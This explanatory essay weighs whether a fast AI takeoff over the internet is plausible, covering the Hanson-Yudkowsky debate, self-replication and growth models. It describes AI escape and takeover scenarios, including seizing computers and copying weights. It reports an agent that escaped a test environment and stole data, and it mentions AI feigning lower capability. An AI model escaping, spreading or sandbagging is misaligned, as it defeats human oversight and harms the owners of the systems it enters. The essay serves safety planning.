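# Whether a fast AI takeoff over the internet is plausible, and how much planning for it is worth doing

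## What a fast takeoff over the internet would involve

"Foom over the internet" is a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system within days or weeks. The system becomes able to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. It copies itself onto computers across the internet and keeps improving there. By the time anyone works out what is happening, it is too capable and widespread to stop. The word "foom" imitates the sound of something shooting upwards. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the idea in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

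Planning for a fast AI takeoff over the internet can be worthwhile even if one is unlikely, just as most households insure against fire. How far planners should assume it will happen depends on their work, according to the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord. They say technical safety researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because it would leave little time for later work and what already existed would matter most. People choosing an overall strategy should not assume one, they say, because their choices may change how likely it is.

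### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the scenario predates the internet and goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (full paragraph reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

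Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the work will take. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its ability for the first time. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into two years, or stops earlier at some physical limit. If each takes twice as long instead, the third doubling is complete after seven years and the tenth after 1,023. Good's premises hold in both cases, but only the first produces an explosion.

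Recursive self-improvement now usually means AI doing research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly to mean an AI rewriting its own thinking procedures. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. In July 2026, Schlak reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI was already optimising small parts of its own software.

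Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that guess has held up well so far, since today's leading models are artificial neural networks. Each model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, which are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the file copies the AI. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The processing power used to train and run models is called compute. Good's paragraph doesn't mention computer networks, but the internet version of the scenario depends on an AI being able to travel over them as a file.

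### The four links

The scenario is a chain of four claims:

1. An AI improves itself very fast.
2. It copies itself across the internet.
3. It goes on improving on the machines it has taken.
4. All this outruns detection and response.

The speed of self-improvement depends on how much each round of research yields and how long the round lasts. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reduces much of this to whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, whose work then produces the next doubling. Evidence for fast self-improvement would include measurements of past research that show returns this high, and AI systems that complete research projects without people.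 Evidence against it would include returns that shrink with every round, and steps that cleverness cannot shorten much, such as a training run that takes weeks. People may be a bottleneck too. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

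To spread, an AI system must replicate itself, which means setting up a working copy on another computer. It has to obtain its own weights, gain access to a machine with enough memory and the right chips, move the weights there and start running them, and the copy has to be able to do the same. The strongest evidence would be a test in which a capable model completed all of these steps unaided, against defences like those of a well-run company. Much weaker results are easy to mistake for this. For example, an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public website, so its success is poor evidence that a company's closely guarded model could get out. The largest models are also hard to spread because they need servers full of specialised chips and cannot run on a hijacked laptop or home router. The number of computers an AI could use is therefore far smaller than the number on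 the internet.

After an AI has taken over some machines, a takeoff would still require it to improve itself on them. A copy can run on one well-equipped server, but training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over connections far faster than an ordinary internet line. An AI on ten thousand captured servers might therefore be ten thousand copies no more capable than the original, which could do a great deal of harm without a takeoff. Continued improvement would be more plausible if large training runs succeeded over ordinary connections on mixed and unreliable hardware, or if big gains could come from better code and small experiments, which scattered machines could handle. It would be less plausible if training over ordinary connections stayed much slower than in a data centre, or worked only when every machine's owner cooperated.

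The captured machines could also speed up the AI's improvement. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes a hardware overhang, in which enough computing hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems and only the software is missing. Once the software arrives, AI power can jump without anyone building a new chip. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the poorly defended internet is such an overhang, and an AI that is improving too slowly to matter seizes it in order to speed up. Spreading then comes before fast improvement and causes it, so the links need not happen in the order they are numbered.

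Whether a takeoff outruns detection and response depends on how long each takes. Somebody has to notice odd network traffic or a slow server, and somebody with the authority to act has to cut the machines off faster than the AI can take new ones. Schlak reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models got out of a protected test environment, reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data, and that several days passed before anyone discovered it. Detection that takes several days would be too slow to stop a takeoff that lasts hours, but tolerable in one that lasts a year. The agent was not improving itself, and the account mentions no copies, so the incident is evidence only about detection time.

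### How the links come apart

A program does not need intelligence to spread between computers. An ordinary computer worm automatically copies itself, unchanged, to each machine it infects. Worms can spread faster than people can stop them, but they have never produced anything like a takeoff.

In the opposite case, an AI improves quickly without having to leave its company's data centre. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a company that runs thousands or millions of copies of its AI to speed up its own research. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models such feedback loops, estimates in the article that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". Millions of copies would enlarge that group enormously. The company would make these copies on purpose and run them on its own chips, so a security team watching for break-ins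 would have nothing to find.

AI systems might also spread before they become much more capable, and keep spreading faster than they improve. The essay *The next ecology* predicts "an internet full of self-replicating hackers" as the precursor to a data centre full of geniuses. On this view, current models are already fast and well coordinated enough to be dangerous. The result would be rogue AI, meaning AI systems outside the control of any person or organisation, perhaps in large numbers. Defenders would face a more familiar kind of security emergency, with many adversaries of roughly known ability.

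The full scenario requires all four links to hold. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. That condition matters because the links are not independent. An AI that had already improved itself far beyond human ability would presumably be better at breaking into computers than any model so far. Experiments on present models may therefore understate how easily it would spread, though they may also overstate it if the test machines are easier targets than real ones. Either way, a successful copying experiment raises the estimate for copying but barely changes the estimate for fast self-improvement.

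### Hours, months or years

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so a takeoff could begin in 2050 and last a week. People use "fast" to mean anything from an afternoon to several years, so those who agree that takeoff will be fast can still disagree about most of what that implies.

In the oldest and most extreme usage, a fast takeoff lasts hours or days, or at most weeks. Yudkowsky in 2008 expected "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions appear in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, counts a takeoff as fast if it takes minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term more broadly, for takeoffs that take days, weeks or months. In 80,000 Hours' "faster" scenario, the intelligence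 explosion takes three to twelve months. A six-month takeoff would be fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and slow by CeSIA's.

The loosest use of "fast takeoff" covers a few years. In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the newsletter writer daveshap applies it to steep progress over the next three years, and complains that a term with such a wide range becomes useless. Serious models also predict takeoffs of this length. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Some people, Astral Codex Ten included, had called that a slow takeoff, which Davidson considers a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, because the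 slope is continuous but nobody would want to try it.

People disagree about takeoff speed partly because they start measuring at different points and partly because they measure different things. Yudkowsky's takeoff could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years depending on the starting point, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which growth sped up more abruptly than that and found two, both before 3000 BC, the earlier of them based on sparse records. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI improving steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output, which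 then jumps, so progress that is gradual in the technology can look sudden in the economic data.

For planning, a fast takeoff is best understood as one that lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to respond in the usual way. Within hours, only defences that already run automatically can help. A few months are enough for a company to shut down a system or a government to issue emergency orders, but seldom for a legislature to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Over a few years, ordinary politics can work, though badly. Foom is the extreme form of fast takeoff, in which one AI system abruptly improves itself and becomes far more capable than all others.

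According to 80,000 Hours, early discussions were about whether takeoff could happen literally overnight, but few people now find this plausible because experiments and training runs still take time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly objects that science and engineering projects do not run on a scale of hours or days. "Few people" is an impression rather than a count, but the reason given is good. 80,000 Hours also cites a survey of AI researchers, published in January 2024, that put the chance of AI becoming vastly more capable than humans within two years of reaching human level at 10%, though it thinks this estimate is too low.

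A slower takeoff could still be dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers a takeoff within months the most dramatic and dangerous case, and extremely important to prepare for. Its scenario takes place inside a data centre and involves no escape over the internet. *What I think if not why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a list of Yudkowsky's positions from the end of the 2008 debate, says that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Another reader doubted that the warning would come so early, because a system whose progress accelerates looks unimpressive for most of its development.

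## The original argument: Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within the century and change almost everything. Hanson thought past trends suggested that the economy might shift, over several years, to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind in weeks. Near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether the growth happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

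Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it again in 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2013 Yudkowsky set out his side at length in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The debate book includes both.

### Optimisation applied to itself

Yudkowsky starts from the idea of an optimisation process, his term for anything that finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, you will almost never get something that can travel. Natural selection and human engineering both find such unlikely designs, though engineers do it much faster.

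Yudkowsky argues that throughout history, the products of optimisation have hardly changed the process that made them. Cats, for example, did not improve the natural selection that produced them. People invented writing and science, which helped them think, but they went on thinking with the same kind of brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because its product would be a better optimiser.

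Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting interest. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. After fifty years, someone who spends the interest has received $500, while someone who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate owns about $11,700 worth. Steady growth (dy/dt = m) has become growth in proportion to the current amount (dy/dt = my). Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why past trends might not continue once an AI's output feeds back into its own ability. He did not believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI.

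He also expected the growth to come in jumps. One development can set off a cascade of others, as when farming produced surpluses, which supported cities, where people invented writing. A single insight can make a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. A feedback loop can also behave very differently on either side of a threshold. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom caused, on average, 1.0006 further atoms to split. The reaction doubled in strength every two minutes, but with an average of 0.9994 it would have died away. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, depending on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. He called the comparison inexact, because an AI has to find a new improvement each time, whereas a nuclear chain reaction repeats the same step.

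The self-improving programs that existed in 2008 were all below the threshold. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb, but it stalled after making some useful changes. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but not again. Yudkowsky concluded from this that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He thought it would improve at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate.

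Hanson found this unpersuasive. He replied that in a real economy dozens of things speed each other up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Almost anything can look explosive if you consider only two of them and leave out diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns was that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but can do vastly more. Hanson answered that a factor of four was far from enough to show that returns don't diminish. Like Good, Yudkowsky had not shown how strong the feedback would be. Researchers have since tried to measure it with mathematical growth models.

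### The internet as a source of computers

Yudkowsky treats the internet as a hardware overhang. He imagines a moderately sophisticated AI, running on a thousand processors, that would need fifty years to make the improvements it plans for itself. The AI then "takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet". Yudkowsky called this "eating the Internet" and thought it might not require anything people would regard as genius. He added that the AI could also rent the machines if it found work that paid for them, so his argument depends on a sudden increase in computing power but not on theft.

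Yudkowsky suggested that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI improve only ten times faster, so fifty years of progress would take five. But every later improvement would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware, and he thought this could push the AI over the threshold.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, described a way for hardware to matter much more. He considered a project that had learned to run emulations, computer copies of human brains, and used them as researchers. In his model, the speed of research is the amount of hardware multiplied by the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run (ds/dt = h × e). The number of researchers per unit rises as research accumulates. If the amount of hardware stays fixed over time, a project with ten times as much reaches every later stage ten times sooner. With ten thousand times as much, fifty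 years of research would take less than two days.

The two-day figure is too optimistic, because the formula treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in the debate that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Some steps depend on others, and experiments take time however many researchers there are. Still, Shulman's point doesn't depend on that figure. If a few thousand people were already making good progress, millions of tireless copies of the best of them would presumably progress much faster.

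Shulman also suggested different sources of hardware. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, or the project could make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. Neither involves breaking into computers, so Shulman's route to a fast takeoff doesn't require an AI to spread across the internet.

A few years later, members of an online forum argued over how fast an AI could spread. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had written that a superhuman machine connected to the internet would be "everywhere moments later". One sceptic doubted that even the US National Security Agency could do that on the president's orders. A defender replied that a well-prepared AI could do it within minutes. The defender found it hard to see how it could happen within seconds, since the AI would have to copy all its code and memories over existing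 connections, but thought the difference didn't matter for safety. The defender cited botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals already run. The largest had reached about 30 million machines.

Botnets are good evidence that someone can control many computers at once, but much weaker evidence that an AI could run on those computers. Another participant in the exchange made this distinction and expected that an AI would need a fair amount of time, and probably better hardware, before it could operate across many machines and survive losing some of them. File size alone makes "minutes" doubtful for today's largest models. A terabyte of model weights would take more than two hours to send over a gigabit connection.

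How useful the captured computers would be depends on what an AI needs to run. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he said there were "no real numbers behind it". If he had been right, hundreds of millions of home and office machines could each have hosted such a mind. Today's largest models cannot run on such machines, so most of the overhang he had in mind would be of little use to them. Companies have since created a different overhang by building huge data centres for AI, but these are in far fewer places.

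### Why one project might pull ahead

Yudkowsky thought a fast-improving AI could outrun its rivals because they mostly couldn't copy its improvements. AI programs in 2008 had so little in common that an advance in one was seldom useful to another. He wrote that even two AIs with identical code might form separate ideas of an apple, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". He therefore expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them and build on each other there.

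Yudkowsky also thought a small lead could grow quickly once the researchers were themselves software. In one thought experiment, a country gets working emulations a day before anyone else, and they think ten thousand times faster than people. An hour gives them more than a year of thinking time, which they can use to make themselves faster still. He meant this to show that races become less stable when the researchers can upgrade themselves, though he said he didn't really believe in this particular future. The internet could widen such a lead too, because an AI that had seized the poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

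Hanson tested the idea on an imaginary company called UberTool, which keeps using its tools to make better tools, all in secret, until it is strong enough to take over the world. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

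Hanson thought Engelbart failed because he lacked a large community of people building and using his tools, not because he had missed some crucial idea. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", he argued, which usually come from such a community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better mouse does not give its inventor a better brain. He also pointed out that a software team still depends on other companies for chips and electricity. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations. It is a good reason to doubt small teams with clever tools, but a weaker reason to doubt a team whose tools can do the research themselves.

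Hanson also looked at the three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans could not pass their better brains on to chimpanzees, so the advantage spread only as humans did. The pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead over everyone else, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected AI advances to spread in a similar way, as projects adopted common standards, traded with each other and copied what worked. The whole industry might then grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

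Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve to take over the world. If an AI project found twenty deep insights and each made the system twice as effective, its ability would grow by a factor of about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough, because he guessed that going from insignificance to taking over the world would take more than twenty orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1 followed by twenty zeros. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect all of that in a week. He expected some years of work to reach the critical point. After that, he thought the AI would need two to six orders of magnitude to get molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and that its power would grow further from there.

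The gain that Hanson dismissed was a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude, which Yudkowsky estimated was enough for the AI to get nanotechnology. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen next, and whether an AI could turn intelligence into physical power with almost no outside help. Yudkowsky thought it could start by ordering proteins online, but Hanson thought that taking over the world might require "more than a few mail-order proteins".

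Yudkowsky argued that people would be left behind even if AIs shared everything with each other, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human brain. This is his strongest reply to Hanson, though making it means giving up the claim that one system must win. Hanson's evidence counts against foom, but much less against a fast takeoff by many AIs together. Hanson addressed that danger by arguing that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to weaken those laws and rights by exterminating people.

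Yudkowsky wanted to build a carefully designed AI with good values before someone else built a dangerous one. Hanson agreed that this would be the only reasonable strategy if a fast takeoff was coming and nobody could stop the other projects. But he warned that most people who thought such a project could succeed would regard it as an act of war, however good its builders' intentions. If AIs could not take over easily, the plan might start a serious conflict needlessly.

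### Christiano takes up the gradual side

By 2021 Paul Christiano had become the main opponent of Yudkowsky's view, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. Christiano accepted that AI would eventually improve AI, but he argued that AI which is mediocre at this would come before AI which is great at it. The mediocre version would speed up research somewhat, so the acceleration would begin earlier and look less abrupt. Companies have a strong incentive to build and sell the mediocre version as soon as they can.

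Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful mediocre version. The first atomic bomb, for example, was not a slight improvement on an earlier one. He also doubted that steady progress would look steady from outside. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also returned to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought the sudden success of humans showed that intelligence has a threshold. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for scientists or engineers, so it could easily have missed large gains for a long time. AI companies, he argued, are always looking for useful abilities and would find such gains early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgets to have a sales department, then opens one and suddenly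 sells millions of products. It doesn't give the chimpanzee analogy much weight because of Christiano's reply, which seems a good one. But the reply doesn't rule out a threshold, because an ability that takes many parts working together might still appear suddenly, even if companies are looking for it.

A more recent case they discussed was the game of Go. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He attributed this large jump to the fact that hardly anyone had been investing in Go programs before, and argued that such jumps become rarer as a technology turns into a large industry. AI is now a very large industry, which favours his side. The most plausible remaining source of a jump is a method that most of the industry has neglected, and the researcher Steven Byrnes has based a modern argument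 on that possibility.

Yudkowsky's most basic reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that the researchers themselves would change. In the 2013 report, he imagined minds that think a million times faster than people. In about 21 hours, they could do as much thinking as a person could in the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He asked why such minds should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. The question is fair, but factories and experiments would not speed up along with the thinking, as Astral Codex Ten also notes.

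Gradual progress would give people warning, and time to test weaker systems and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. Yudkowsky argued that the warning might fail even if the underlying progress was smooth. Regulation could keep useful AI off the market, so that the economy showed little sign of it, and an AI with hostile aims could pretend to be less capable than it was. Such deception is the more serious problem for anyone relying on detection, because Christiano's intermediate systems would help defenders only if tests revealed what those systems could do.

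### Whose predictions came true

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate, scores the two men on the predictions that could be checked by then. Its author thinks Hanson "probably does a little better", but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Lenat's later project, Cyc, tried to make a computer intelligent by having people enter millions of facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky said he would not fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Today's models learn from data instead and have far surpassed it, and Hanson had already retreated somewhat from his view by 2011. Yudkowsky also did better in expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations, though Hanson had thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first.

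Hanson was right that AI projects would come to resemble each other, while Yudkowsky expected almost the opposite. Almost all AI projects now use neural networks, and most use the same basic design, the transformer. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, an improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text. People routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. They can even average the weights of two closely related models and get a sensible mixture of both.

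The retrospective also sides with Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than bigger computers. Hanson wrote after the 2011 debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That describes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current era of AI. Its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months.

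Developments since then have also mostly fit Hanson's picture of competitors learning from each other better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project far ahead. Several of the companies doing the largest training runs have stayed close to each other in capability, and nobody working alone has overtaken them. But these runs need so much capital that only a few companies and their backers can pay for them, so the field is narrower than the broad community of developers Hanson described.

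Some of the scoring is open to challenge. Hanson liked Cyc because he thought an AI's knowledge mattered more than its design. Models trained on enormous amounts of text suggest he was half right, although nobody enters their facts by hand. Computing power and algorithms are also hard to score separately, because larger computers helped so much only when researchers had methods that could use them. Companies may also stop sharing their best methods, in which case improvements could stay local for commercial reasons rather than the ones Yudkowsky gave.

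The importance of computing power is also a weaker reason to expect slow growth than it looks. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that growth would be slower because an AI would have to obtain more hardware. That is true of an AI in a basement, but a company that needs a giant data centre to train a model can afterwards use the same data centre to run many copies of it. The company is then close to the position Shulman described in 2008, with AI software researchers in place of emulated brains and the hardware already installed.

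None of the scored predictions tests whether self-improvement runs away, so Hanson's better record is only indirect evidence on that question. Yudkowsky did say his theory would be wrong if programmers pushed an AI past the level of a very smart human and it kept improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. So far people have done much of the work of improving AI, and progress will test his theory more directly as AI does more of the research.

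## Self-improvement inside AI companies: models and evidence

Several recent attempts to measure the feedback that Yudkowsky and Hanson debated build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research. They concern AI in a company's own data centre, supported by the company's chips and staff, so they apply only to the first step of the scenario.

### The growth equation

In the model, A is the efficiency of AI software. If researchers get the same performance from half the computing power, A doubles. One simple measure of A is how much training it takes to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that A rose 700-fold on that measure between 2019 and 2026.

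In Jones's model, the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how much they have already found:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the staff speeds up progress by only about 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, every doubling of A would take the same effort as the last. The higher β is, the faster the required effort rises. With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth slows.

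Things change once the software can do the research. Research labour is then the amount of compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency (L = C × A), because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate increases as A rises, even with no additional chips. If β is larger, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

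Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and self-improvement accelerates when r is above 1. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 5.8 years instead of ten. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 instead, r falls to 0.67, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the same gain takes 20 years.

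How fast the process goes depends on how long the first doubling takes and how far r is above 1, so an r above 1 doesn't by itself produce a takeoff within weeks.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider an AI that can do every step of AI research and development, from choosing research questions to testing the next system. They expect progress to jump as soon as such an AI exists, because a company could run many copies of it. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r.

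To estimate r, they compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research could create dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed compute.

The number of researchers is a weak measure of research effort, though. AI researchers have also had increasing compute for their experiments, and if that produced some of the progress, counting only researchers overstates the returns. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as well. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year while staff and chips also roughly tripled, which makes r almost exactly 1.

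That is the borderline, and the estimate is too rough to show which side the true value is on. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly software progress that range from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.8 with the lower figure and about 2.1 with the higher one.

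The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't justified. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and people. By one leading estimate, the industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period.

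The model already includes that decline as β, so even a large decline doesn't rule out an acceleration. To keep up the same pace while productivity fell eighteenfold, the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years, which makes r about 5 for chips, far above the threshold. AI software may have much lower returns, and a count of research effort leaves out much of the cost of chip factories. Thorstad's more general complaint holds up better, because there is little evidence that r is above 1 for AI software.

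### Compute and training time

Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles that could stop an explosion even if r is high enough. One is compute for experiments. AI researchers are easy to copy, but they need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers could make a lot of progress with the same chips if careful thinking can replace some experiments, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for chips.

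In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model to the data and got conflicting answers.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as the software improves. Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, also published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates a company whose compute for experiments never grows while its amount of AI labour rises with the quality of its software.

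The weak point in their reply is that experiments will need less compute only if new algorithms also work well in small runs. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, many improvements would be useless until the company had more chips, and progress with fixed compute would stall. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. A company that couldn't get more chips would look for algorithms that suited the compute it had.

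AI may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose building a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI cuts the cost of one almost to zero. The total cost falls by about half, and further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing code run faster, but some of those gains are limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

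None of these bottlenecks is certain. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In a note published by METR (2026), they wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The second obstacle is that training each new generation of AI could take months, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs too, and could do so repeatedly. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much shorter the runs can get.

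### Generation time

A company has to finish an improvement before it can use it to make the next one. The time that one round of self-improvement takes is its generation time. The growth equation leaves this delay out, because it treats every gain in A as feeding back at once. Toby Ord, Cotton-Barratt's co-author on the planning advice, works out the consequences of the delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

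When r is above 1, the growth equation has a vertical asymptote, a date by which A becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, perhaps after A has grown enormously. Ord shows that the asymptote depends on something the equation leaves out.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite on every date. Ord proves that this holds however much each round adds. A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds come before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

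The time each round takes also has to shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The rounds eventually become shorter than any length you choose, but a thousand of them take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink quickly enough, each one can add very little, and the gains can even get smaller every time, provided that they add up without limit.

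Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AIs take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and because the AIs run on those computers, they then work twice as fast. The second doubling therefore takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

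Now suppose that no doubling can ever take less than three months, perhaps because making and installing new chips takes at least that long. Nothing changes for the first 3.75 years:

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Year reached, with no floor | Year reached, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
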